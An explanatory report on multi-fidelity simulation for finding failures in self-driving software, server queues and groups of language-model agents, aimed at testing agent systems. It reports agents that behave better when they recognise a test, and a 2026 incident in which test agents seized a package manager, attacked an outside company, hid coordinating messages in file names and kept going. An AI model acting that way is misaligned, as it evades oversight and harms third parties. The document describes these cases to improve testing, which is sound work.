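Researchers who test self-driving software have gone further in combining simulators to find failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini had to handle a pedestrian crossing the road in one scenario and another car cutting in during the other, while FrenetiX had to change lanes in highway traffic. The high-fidelity simulators model the physics in detail, and for Autoware Mini the sensors too. The low-fidelity ones simplify the car's motion and give the program exact information about its surroundings, so a test runs 1.8 to 4 times faster.

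The search varies numbers such as the pedestrian's speed, keeps the scenarios that come closest to an accident and creates new ones from them. Before each test, a classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators agree on whether the scenario fails. If it is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simulator that needs less compute, and otherwise in the one that needs more. Sorokin and colleagues trained the classifiers on 592 scenarios that they had run in both simulators.

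They repeated each search six times with a fixed time limit and counted only failures that the expensive simulator confirmed:

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the expensive simulator alone, while running that simulator 31 per cent fewer times. It also found 1.6 times as many as a rival method that predicts how dangerous a scenario is without running any simulator. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this is because predicting whether two simulators agree is easier than predicting how a whole driving program will behave.

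The classifiers' training data also required 592 expensive runs, which reduces SimFusion's saving in expensive runs to about 18 per cent. Reusing the classifiers in further searches would bring the saving closer to 31 per cent.

#### How much the classifier contributed

Sorokin and colleagues tested whether the classifier mattered by replacing it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures than this control for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the expensive simulator is needed, not from having two simulators.

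About 70 per cent of SimFusion's improvement over the expensive simulator alone came from mixing cheap and expensive simulators, and the classifier added the rest. For Autoware Mini, SimFusion averaged about 212 failures per search, compared with about 100 for the expensive simulator alone. Choosing between the simulators at random must have found roughly 180. For FrenetiX, the figures are 44 for SimFusion, 36 for random choice and 16 for the expensive simulator alone.

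It isn't clear why random mixing works so well. Speed can't be the whole explanation, since SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the slower simulator in the cut-in scenario and still found more failures. Perhaps the faster simulator scores near misses differently, which keeps the search from returning to the same few accidents. A company considering training such a classifier should first try choosing between the simulators at random.

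SimFusion also left many failures undiscovered. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator and reran them in the expensive one. Twenty per cent of them failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in the highway scenario.

#### From vehicles to language-model agents

The general procedure should also work for agents. A tester can run some scenarios at both levels, learn where the results differ, and confirm every failure in the detailed simulation. The savings are even larger for agents, because the abstract simulation uses thousands of times less compute than the detailed one, rather than 1.8 to 4 times.

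However, the driving scenarios had at most eleven adjustable numbers, which is why a few hundred paired runs were enough to learn from. A scenario for the voting company includes a code change and a set of instructions, and the interaction-level simulation reduces the change to a label. A classifier given only the label can't predict which risky changes the agents will misjudge. It would need the change itself as input, and probably far more paired runs.

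The search also needs a score for how close each run came to failure. For a car, this can be the distance to the pedestrian, and the number of approvals would work for the voting company. But an agent that leaks a password may give no sign in earlier runs that it was close to doing so.

Finally, agents may vote differently when a tester repeats a scenario. Two simulations can therefore disagree by chance, and the tester has to repeat runs to learn where they really differ.

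### Adapting cheap failures to the detailed simulator

A failure found in a low-fidelity simulation may not occur in exactly the same form in a high-fidelity one, but a similar failure may. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the low-fidelity failure as a starting point for the high-fidelity search. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances, such as how a pedestrian moves and how noisy the sensors are, and searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a collision.

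Koren and colleagues first let the program find a collision in a fast simulator. They then start the detailed simulator a few moments before that collision, so the program has to learn only the last steps. Each time it succeeds, they move the starting point further back, until they reach the beginning. If it fails from five successive starting points, they discard the collision as a false alarm. Most of the early attempts are short, so many false alarms take little computing time to reject.

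In four comparisons, this method needed between 4.7 and 44 per cent as many detailed simulation steps as a search that used only the detailed simulator. In the best case, it took 6,330 detailed steps instead of 135,000, after 100,000 steps in the less detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues do not show how much the results varied between repeats, so the percentages may partly be due to chance. Also reusing what the program had learned in the less detailed simulator sometimes saved even more steps, but in several other cases the search then found no failure.

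The voting company could do something similar, because a tester can save the board, the agents' memories and the files, and restart from any point. Suppose the interaction-level simulation predicts that a long run of harmless changes will lead the group to accept a risky one. The tester first shows real agents a board with forty-seven approvals and a risky change. If they reject the change, the prediction was probably a false alarm, and the company has paid for one vote instead of a simulated month. If they accept the change, the tester starts earlier, with a few harmless changes before the risky one, and checks whether the agents reach that board on their own.

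### Four levels for overloaded computer systems

Amazon's engineers use a longer sequence of models for metastable failures, which resemble the overloaded job queue. In a metastable failure, a brief surge overloads a system, which stays overloaded after the surge has passed. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can process ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times.

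When about fifty requests are waiting, a new one takes five seconds to reach the front, so its client times out and sends another. If every attempt times out, five new requests a second become as many as thirty attempts a second, three times what the server can process, and the retries alone keep the queue full.

Isaacs and colleagues study this server at four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Time for an analysis |
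|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Average rates of arrivals, service and retries | Seconds |
| Event simulation | Individual requests, timers and retries | Minutes |
| Emulator | Real network software on real machines, but no real work | Hours |
| Stress test | The actual service | Hours or more |

In the mathematical model, the server tends to get stuck once about forty requests are queued and at least thirty more are waiting to retry. The model also predicts that a server with room for 150 requests in its queue is unlikely to recover from a surge, but one with room for 35 should. The event simulation confirmed both predictions with a ten-minute surge of fifteen requests a second. The shorter queue helps because a request at the back waits only about 3.5 seconds, within the time limit. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, in which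 a 200-second surge filled a queue that had not emptied 600 seconds after the surge ended.

Each level determines what the next one has to examine. Isaacs and colleagues say that a few dozen simulation runs can test the results of many thousands of mathematical analyses. Only one configuration reaches the stress test, because being able to cause the failure on demand even once is already useful to engineers.

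If two neighbouring levels disagree, the engineers correct the more abstract one. In one such disagreement, the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher in the emulator than in the event simulation. Isaacs and colleagues had not found the cause when they published.

For the fifty voters, the tester could calculate steady states for thousands of combinations of *β*, *h* and group size, simulate individual votes for the few dozen combinations near the limit, and run real agents on the handful that still look dangerous. But the tester could miss failures this way, because each more detailed test covers only the combinations selected using the simpler ones. The emulator might show that the scheduling of work on real processors causes a collapse, but the tester would not run it on a configuration that the mathematical model had predicted to be safe.

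### Reserving runs for failures the cheap model cannot show

All of these methods are weak when the interaction-level simulation leaves out the cause of a failure. Suppose agents sometimes accept a risky change because they misread a comment in the code. The interaction-level simulation has no code comments, so it never shows this failure and *X* is zero in every run. The correction *α*(*X̄<sub>m</sub>* − *X̄<sub>n</sub>*) is then zero too, and the 10,000 interaction-level runs don't improve the estimate.

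For estimation, this only wastes $100, because the 100 detailed runs are a random sample and still give an unbiased estimate. A search can do worse than it would without the cheap model, because the model directs detailed runs away from the scenarios where the failure occurs. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may hurt the search for failures that have no close counterpart in the cheap simulator, and that using it to compute a total failure probability could lead to a serious underestimate.

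The remedy is to reserve some detailed runs for scenarios chosen at random, whatever the cheap model predicts. If a failure occurs in 5 per cent of scenarios, the chance that 60 such runs include it at least once is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx0.95.$$

Rarer failures quickly make this expensive:

| Share of scenarios in which the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 60 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Cost at $40 a run |
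|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 | about $2,400 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 | about $12,000 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | about $120,000 |

The tester can save some of this money by choosing the reserved runs only from scenarios the cheap model does not flag, because the search already covers the flagged ones. If the model flags 30 per cent of scenarios and misses a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of all scenarios, that failure occurs in about 7 per cent of the unflagged ones, so 41 runs are enough.

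Reserving detailed runs for unflagged scenarios reduces the number of failures a search finds. With the abstract model scored earlier, a company finds 14 failures if it uses 30 detailed runs on the 30 flagged scenarios. If it uses ten of those runs on random unflagged scenarios instead, it finds about nine failures in the other 20 and has a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six that the model missed. This is usually worthwhile, because the 14 failures may all have the same cause, in which case the company learns little from the last five, whereas one missed failure may reveal a kind that the abstract model would not have shown however many times it was run.

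People should also read at least some of the transcripts from the reserved runs, because an automatic detector counts only events the tester has already defined and can miss other failures.

### Mixing levels within one run

The methods so far use one level of detail for each run. A tester can also simulate some agents in detail and others with less compute in the same run.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, did this with up to ten million simulated people who respond to news of a chemical attack on a subway. In each of eight rounds, every person chooses one of five options, which can depend on what their neighbours did in the previous round. With ten million people, asking a language model for every choice would take 80 million calls.

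APS instead groups people with similar profiles and asks the model about a few representatives of each group. It also asks the model directly about people whose profiles are too unusual for any representative to match well. Everyone else gets a mixture of the most similar representatives' answers.

Copied answers can be systematically wrong, so in every round the system also asks the model about a random sample of the people whose answers it copied. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the estimated probability that person *i* chooses a certain option, *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the model actually chooses it for that person and 0 otherwise, and *ψ<sub>i</sub>* the probability that person *i* is in the sample *U*. The corrected share of the population that chooses the option is

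$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in U}\frac{y_i-h_i}{\psi_i}.$$

Suppose the copied answers put 40 per cent of the population and 41 per cent of the sample on one option, but in the sample the model chose that option 46 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same chance of being in the sample, the corrected share is about 45 per cent. This is the control-variate estimate with *α* = 1 and the copied answers as the cheap model.

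In a test with 10,000 people, Zheng, Gao and colleagues compared the results with those of a simulation that queried the model about every person. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. With the same number of calls, the random checks reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019.

APS has not yet combined large savings with close agreement with the full simulation. With ten million people, it used 210,000 calls, 381 times fewer than the full simulation. The final divergence was 0.094, well below the 0.191 and 0.264 of two competing methods but still large. For comparison, the divergence between a 50–50 split and an 80–20 split in a two-option vote is smaller. Only 54 per cent of people ended up with the same answer as in the full simulation. In a run with 10,000 people, the divergence was much lower, at 0.014, but APS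 used only 3.8 times fewer calls than the full simulation.

The random checks also correct only the reported totals. The next round still starts from the uncorrected copies, so any errors in them affect what people see their neighbours doing. In a system with a tipping point, these errors could push the whole group to the wrong outcome, even if the current round's total has been corrected.

In the comparison with ten million people, one of the two competing methods was a learned replacement, a small model trained to imitate the language model's answers. It did worse than APS, although it used eight million calls for its training data. But in a comparison with 10,000 people and the same number of calls for each method, another learned replacement reached 0.017, a method based on ordinary stratified sampling 0.016, and APS 0.011, so the simpler methods are worth trying first. Saves, Palar and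 colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn that two learned replacements can be equally accurate while relying on different causes. They may then disagree about what will happen when the company changes the system.

Using representatives can also exaggerate the effect of chance. Suppose the company saves money by running five of the fifty reviewers and counting each vote ten times. In the stuck state calculated earlier, with about forty-seven approvals on the board, each agent has about a 6 per cent chance of rejecting the change. If two of the five reject it in the same round, the board drops to thirty approvals, which is below the tipping point, and the simulated group recovers. This happens in about 3 per cent of rounds. With fifty separate votes, at least fifteen agents would have to reject the change in the same round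 for the group to recover, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. The five representatives would therefore make a firmly stuck group appear to recover regularly. The tester can avoid this by using the real agents only to measure the probability of each answer, and then drawing fifty separate votes from those probabilities.

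## Checking the levels against each other and against deployment

An abstract simulation earns trust by agreeing with a more detailed one, which in turn has to agree with real use. For the fifty voters, the checks get more expensive in this order:

1. Give both levels the same fifty votes and see whether they reach the same decision.
2. Compare the predicted and actual answers of single agents on changes and boards that the tester did not use for fitting.
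3. Let both levels run whole votes and compare the outcomes.
4. Make the same alteration at both levels, such as clearing the board, and compare its effects.
5. Compare the predictions with a supervised pilot.

The tester should explain a disagreement at one step before starting the next, because it will usually reappear there and be harder to trace.

### Three grades of agreement

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce the results of Axelrod's culture model in another simulation, Sugarscape. In Axelrod's model, villages on a grid copy cultural features from their neighbours, more often from those that already resemble them, until nothing more can change. The model's output is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain. Sugarscape was a much richer artificial society, so the team switched off movement, trade and combat and installed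 Axelrod's copying rule.

They distinguish three grades of agreement:

- **Numerical identity:** both models give the same numbers.
- **Distributional equivalence:** results vary from run to run, but statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart.
- **Relational equivalence:** both models show the same relations between causes and effects, for instance that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid grows.

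The tests found no difference in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape 9.23. The likely cause was a difference in how the models chose which village acted next, which the team had noticed but judged too small to matter. Sugarscape activated every village once per round, whereas Axelrod's model picked villages at random, so some acted several times before others acted at all. When the team changed Sugarscape to random picking, the difference in results disappeared. A model of the fifty voters could go wrong in the same way if it went through the reviewers in turn while the real system picked them at random.

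The two models still agreed relationally before the correction, since both had fewer regions on the 20-by-20 grid than on the 10-by-10 one. Whether that is enough depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim about a failure | Agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| It can happen | One example that also occurs in the detailed simulation |
| It starts under certain conditions | Relational: the same condition makes it more common at both levels |
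| It happens at a certain rate | Distributional: the rates match within a stated tolerance |
| It takes a certain form | Distributional, for the feature in question, such as which agent loses out |

Any number that doesn't depend on chance should be exactly the same in the simulations and the real system. If the protocol-level simulation and the real system count the same fifty votes differently, one of them has a bug.

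### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

If 12 of 200 detailed runs fail and 9 of 200 abstract runs do, the failure rates are 6 and 4.5 per cent, and a standard test finds no significant difference. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

$$1.5\pm1.96\times100\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}+\frac{0.045\times0.955}{200}},$$

or about −3 to +6. A company that can tolerate a gap of 3 points needs the whole interval to lie between −3 and +3. Here the true gap could be twice the tolerance.

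Axtell and colleagues saw in their own tests that counting "no significant difference" as success gives a tester an incentive to use small samples, which rarely show significant differences. With only 20 runs at each level, 6 failures at one level and 1 at the other would still pass.

The remedy is to state the tolerance first and then collect enough runs for the interval to fit inside it. If the rates stayed at 6 and 4.5 per cent, this would take about 1,700 runs at each level. Even with unlimited runs of the abstract simulation, the company would still need about 960 detailed runs, which would cost over $38,000 at $40 each.

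Running both levels on the same scenarios can narrow the interval for the difference in their failure rates. If 8 of the 200 scenarios fail at both levels, 4 only in the detailed simulation and 1 only in the abstract one, the rates are the same as before but the interval shrinks to about −0.7 to +3.7 percentage points. Two simulations could also each fail in 6 per cent of scenarios without having any failing scenarios in common, which pairing would reveal. The tester should therefore report misses and false alarms as well as the difference in rates.

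### A fitted model and 9,600 communities

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far between a simple rule and groups of language models. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents for eight rounds each. Each community discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. In each round, every agent sent its contacts a short message giving its position and one reason. Messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts arrived in separate inboxes.

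The fitted model ignores what the messages say. It gives the probability that an agent takes the first of the two positions as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aF+bU+g)}}.$$

*F* is the sum of the friendly contacts' opinions, each counted as +1 or −1, and *U* is the same sum for unfriendly contacts. The agent's own leaning, *g*, depends on its assigned personality or expertise and on the question. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, *a* was about 3.0 and *b* about −0.5. An agent with no leaning and a single contact would adopt that contact's opinion 95 per cent of the time if the contact were friendly and 38 per cent of the time if unfriendly.

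El and colleagues scored predictions so that always predicting no change scores 50 per cent for the next round. Across four small models, the rule scored 75 to 86 per cent when given the current opinions and used to predict the next ones. Given only the starting opinions and used to generate every later round, it scored 61 to 77 per cent. Its scores changed little on new questions. On three kinds of network absent from the fitting data, it scored 85 to 98 per cent for the next round and 60 to 89 per cent for whole runs with GPT-4o-mini. In communities of 64 agents that mixed GPT-5.6-sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored about 80 per cent for the next round and just under 70 per cent for whole runs.

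The rule was better at predicting the mix of outcomes. El and colleagues sorted communities into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that overturned it. The predicted share of each type was wrong by 3 to 5 percentage points on average and by about 10 at worst. These shares cannot be used to predict which community will overturn its majority. Perhaps nothing could predict that reliably, because communities with the same members, question and network often ended differently when El and colleagues ran them again.

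The mix of outcomes may be enough for a company that wants to know how often groups go wrong. But El and colleagues observed their communities without altering them, and they leave to future work whether the fitted numbers predict what happens after someone removes a contact or changes a message.

### Better predictions of agents, worse forecasts of groups

In September 2026, Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of these runs to find out which information a simple model needs. Unlike El and colleagues' rule, the main versions of his models leave out the question and the agents' personalities. He compared his models in 16 settings, combining four language models, two types of question, and tests on new questions with or without new networks.

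Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours, not just the group average, improved predictions of the agent's next opinion in all 16 settings. Forecasts of the group's average opinion improved less consistently. On new questions, their error fell by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. When the networks were also new, the estimated gain was similar, but its confidence interval included zero until Itkin added information about the questions and personalities.

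In one setting the two rankings were exactly reversed. It concerns Llama 3.1 8B on political statements, with new questions and networks:

| What the model knows | Error for single agents (log loss) | Error for the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin singled out this setting because the reversal is especially clear there, so it is not typical. But it shows how badly a tester could go wrong by choosing a model for its accuracy on single agents.

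In an experiment with 20 new statements, adding opinions from the previous two rounds to a model's inputs made its group forecasts worse for Gemma agents and better for Qwen agents. Itkin then fixed his models and comparisons in advance and collected responses to 24 further statements. The new responses confirmed neither effect for forecasts that started from the initial opinions, so the first experiment does not establish that the two language models use past opinions differently.

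Past opinions did help with Qwen when the forecast started after three observed rounds. But a model with two numbers, the chances that an agent keeps each of the two opinions, had about a tenth of the squared error of a network model fitted to the same three rounds. Any check of a surrogate should include a baseline this simple.

#### Why accuracy for one step is not enough

Apart from errors that grow from round to round, there are two reasons why good predictions of single agents may give bad group forecasts.

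Agents can make the same error together. Suppose all fifty reviewers vote at the same moment based on one test report, which wrongly clears a dangerous change half the time. Each agent then approves with probability 0.5, and a surrogate that uses this number matches every agent's approval rate exactly. But if the surrogate draws the votes independently, it predicts about 25 approvals, whereas the real count is always 0 or 50.

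Many tiny errors also leave room for a large one. A standard bound that Itkin uses limits the error in the forecast of any group quantity to

$$R\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}},$$

where *R* is the range of that quantity. *D* measures the total mismatch, which is the sum of the errors in all the individual predictions plus any dependence between agents that the surrogate ignores. Near an even split, a probability that is wrong by 7 percentage points adds about 0.01 to *D*. Ten rounds of fifty votes then give *D* = 5 and a bound of about 1.6 on the error in the probability of acceptance. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points, every individual probability would have to be right to within about half a point.

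The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, but the only way to check is to simulate a whole group with the surrogate and compare the result with a group of real agents.

### Replacing agents a few at a time

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, made this comparison in steps. Their system, Light Society, uses a small neural network to imitate a language model that plays people with opinions on a contested statement. In a network of 10,000 agents, they replaced the language model with the small neural network for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the decisions.

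The opinion curves stayed "qualitatively consistent" at all five levels: agreement with the statement first fell and then recovered, with the turning points in nearly the same place. This is good evidence of relational equivalence. It is weaker evidence about rates, and it comes from a population 100,000 times smaller than the billion agents in the main simulation.

Guan and colleagues also repeated a billion-agent simulation five times, and the results differed by less than 0.01 per cent. This shows that chance matters little in a population of this size, but a surrogate with the wrong response would give equally consistent wrong results.

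Replacing real agents with surrogates a few at a time helps locate the source of an error. If the result shifts when only a tenth of the agents are surrogates, the surrogates probably react wrongly to situations that real agents create. If it shifts only near full replacement, the surrogates may be leading each other into situations that real agents would avoid.

The tester has to replace every agent with a surrogate, because a mixed group can behave correctly even when the surrogates are faulty. In the voting example, suppose the real agents have a bias of 0.2, which lets the group get stuck near full approval, and the surrogates wrongly have a bias of 0.3, which does not. According to the mean-field calculation, a mixed group can still get stuck as long as surrogates make up less than about 63 per cent of it. The test would look fine with a quarter or half of the agents replaced. With three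 quarters replaced, the stuck state disappears, and a tester who relied on the surrogates alone would have missed the failure.

### Making the same change at both levels

Companies usually simulate a system because they want to change it. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) uses an epidemic example to show that a surrogate can match the current system perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of a change.

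Dyer and colleagues' detailed simulation tracks every person on a grid. People catch the disease from neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. The surrogates predict only how many people are in each state. The researchers trained one set of surrogates on ordinary epidemics and another on a mixture of ordinary epidemics and ones with a lockdown, during which nobody could infect anyone else. They then tested each set on new epidemics with and without a lockdown.

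| Type of surrogate | Error if trained without lockdowns | Error if trained with lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic equations only | 2.24 | 0.82 |
| Neural network only | 4.94 | 0.35 |
| Equations and neural network | 1.85 | 0.34 |

In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the detailed simulation the lockdown reduced them. On ordinary epidemics, the same surrogate was slightly more accurate than the one trained with lockdowns, so a tester who checked only ordinary epidemics would have chosen the wrong one.

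Dyer and colleagues aim for a simplification in which altering a model and then simplifying it gives the same result as simplifying it and then altering it. This is the usual condition for a valid simplification, with an alteration in place of a step in time. They average the error over all the alterations considered. A low average can hide a large error for one alteration, so the tester should look at each separately.

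For the voting company, the list might include clearing the board, adding three agents that always reject, and showing a tally instead of separate votes. If the group always hovers around forty-seven approvals, a response function fitted to its logs has hardly any data on an empty or evenly split board. It may reproduce the logs very well and still be useless for predicting what clearing the board would do. Predicting the effect of a tally requires a new measurement, because the surrogate has no setting for how the votes are displayed.

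### Plausible behaviour and valid behaviour

Agreement between two simulations is not evidence that they match reality if both make the same mistake. Language models add to the danger because their fluent output can make a simulation seem right when nobody has compared it with anything. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review simulations in which language models play people. They warn that small faults in each agent, such as a drift towards the average and socially acceptable answer, can add up to an artificial consensus in the group. Larooij and Törnberg had already criticised researchers in a 2025 review for judging such simulations mainly by how believable they seem.

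Taillandier and colleagues consider these simulations useful for games and, under certain conditions, for suggesting hypotheses. A pattern should still appear when the random seed, the wording of the prompts or the language model changes. They think current methods don't support precise forecasts of real societies.

The voting company is in a better position, because its simulated reviewers are the same software as its real ones. But the developers who submit changes are people, and simulating them would raise all of these problems.

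#### When only the simulated user changes

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much a simulated user can affect an agent's success rate. They gave one agent, based on GPT-5.5, 375 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or repairing a phone connection, and varied only the language model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across seven simulated customers, and on airline tasks from 64 to 92 per cent. They ran each task only once with each simulated customer, but chance alone could hardly produce a gap of 15 points over so many tasks.

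The simulated customer also broke its instructions in 24.4 per cent of successful conversations, so success rates missed many bad simulations. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, for example by opening with a name and phone number. This barely affected success, but the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so the test did not cover some of the work it was meant to.

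Jain and Sandhu checked whether the customers followed instructions, not whether they resembled real people. A language model wrote the criteria and judged the conversations, and only one person audited a sample. In telephone tasks, they could compare the model's verdicts with the customer's recorded actions. Of 54 conversations in which the customer failed to take a required step, 23 passed every criterion.

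Simulated developers could make the voting company's test too easy in the same way. A simulated developer might warn the reviewers by explaining that its change removes a security check, which a hurried human might not mention. The company should use change descriptions from its archive, excluding any that mention a danger found only later.

#### Pilots and drills

In a pilot, the agents vote on real changes while people make the final decisions. If wrongly accepted changes are rare, the pilot may not contain any. The company can still check the interaction-level simulation's predictions of how approvals are distributed and how often an agent reverses its vote, since both can be observed every day. If those predictions are wrong, the simulation's prediction about rare failures deserves little trust.

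But a model can predict ordinary days correctly and still be wrong about what happens when a dangerous change follows a board full of approvals. The company can test that case directly by submitting a dangerous change as a drill when the board is full, and blocking its release whatever the agents decide.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in real use. Developers have reported that some models' reasoning has included statements that a scenario looks like a test, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

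The 300 clean runs discussed earlier put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate. But if the agents recognised 40 per cent of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 180 runs count as evidence about deployment, and the limit rises to about 1.7 per cent. If they did so in all 300, the runs place no limit on the failure rate in deployment. The worst case for a tester is that dangerous scenarios look the most artificial, because runs of those scenarios then provide the least evidence about deployment.

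The problem doesn't affect a protocol-level search over every permitted action, because no language model takes part in it. It does affect an interaction-level simulation, through the measurements used to build it. Two hundred queries with invented boards may look more like a test to the agent than one vote in the middle of a working day, and the resulting response function would then describe an agent that behaves better than it does in deployment. Agreement with a detailed simulation would not reveal this error if the agents recognised that simulation as a test too.

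A tester can look for the effect by mixing real records with artificial ones and asking the model which are which. If it can tell them apart, the tester should find and remove whatever gives the artificial ones away. The tester can also compare the agents' answers to matched pairs of real and invented changes. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so if its reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

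### Agents that coordinated an attack during a test

A 2026 incident raises the question of what any of these levels could have predicted. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* summarises OpenAI's later account. The agents had gained control of an internal package manager, a service that supplies software to other programs, and left each other messages in its file names. They shared attack methods, and some justified continuing by pointing out that others were doing it too.

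A protocol-level model could have shown that such coordination was possible, but only if it included an action that nobody had permitted, an agent taking over the package manager. Security engineers often include such actions by assuming that an attacker controls one component. With that assumption, a search would quickly have found that the tests connected to the package manager could all exchange messages with each other. That would have been reason enough to separate the tests, whatever the agents were like.

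An interaction-level simulation could have estimated how far the behaviour would spread, but only if someone had measured how an agent responds to learning that others are attacking. Even then, the estimate could easily have been too high. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the readers were probably more receptive than a randomly chosen agent. OpenAI cleared the first message board without having noticed what it was, and the agents later set up another. A simple model might have missed this and predicted that deleting the messages would end the coordination.

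The tests were themselves a detailed-agent simulation, since they ran real models with real tools in an environment meant to be closed. Their designers treated each run as separate, but truly separate runs would never have shown the coordination.

The incident is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse cyberattacks. Anderson also cautions that many details are still unclear. Still, the incident shows that a company should run the protocol-level check on its test environment before putting capable agents into it.

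### Whether toy games say anything about advanced agents

Many of the experiments that supply numbers for abstract models are games with a few simple moves. Tilli (2026), in *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, argues that such experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. She proposes studying properties of agents instead. Some of these can be observed in a single agent, and others only when it interacts with other agents. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property and separately work out how that property affects groups.

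This point has considerable merit. For example, the crowding that held back Opus 4.6 agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment mostly disappeared with later models.

The best reply is that the second half of the proposal needs simple models. The strength of conformity, *β*, is the kind of property Tilli has in mind, and the equation for the fifty voters shows how it affects a group. That equation holds for any agents whose responses follow the S-shaped curve, however capable they are. Likewise, a queue that can process 100 requests a second overloads at the same point whoever sends them. The experiment's measurement of *β* will go out of date, but the model will still show which values are dangerous.

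This reply does not solve the problem for predictions of rates, and the proposal shares it, because properties such as conformity also vary with the question and the prompt. A more advanced agent may also stop following the curve, for instance if it asks the other agents for their reasons before voting.

### When to repeat the checks

A new version of a language model can change every measured number without changing the rules. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted older models of human opinion to language models that discussed contested topics in writing. The most useful addition was a pull towards an opinion that depended on the language model and the topic, which reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. A new language model will probably have a different pull, and the forecasts will then be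 wrong even if the agents influence each other as before. Learned surrogates have the same weakness. Zheng, Gao and colleagues point out that a surrogate trained to imitate one language model generally needs new data and retraining for another model, prompt format or population.

| What changes | Search of the rules | Response functions | Runs with full agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Keep | Measure again | Repeat, including some random scenarios |
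| Tools or permissions | Repeat | Measure again | Repeat |
| Prompt or display of the board | Keep, if the rules are the same | Measure again | Repeat near tipping points |
| Number of agents | Repeat, unless a proof covers any number | Measure again if agents see more votes | Repeat near tipping points |
| Kinds of code change submitted | Keep | Measure the new kinds | Repeat for the new kinds |

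As a quick first test after each update, the company can show the new agent an evenly split board 1,000 times and compare its answers with 1,000 from the old agent. A fall in the share of rejections from 77 to 69 per cent would be enough to let the group get stuck, and this test would almost certainly detect it. With 200 answers from each agent, the test would miss the fall more often than not.

If the quick test finds no change, the company can postpone the full measurement. It still needs the random runs with full agents, because a new model may have learned to do something that the old response function cannot represent, such as writing a program that polls a queue thirty times a second. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where the provider offers one and otherwise repeat the quick test on a schedule.
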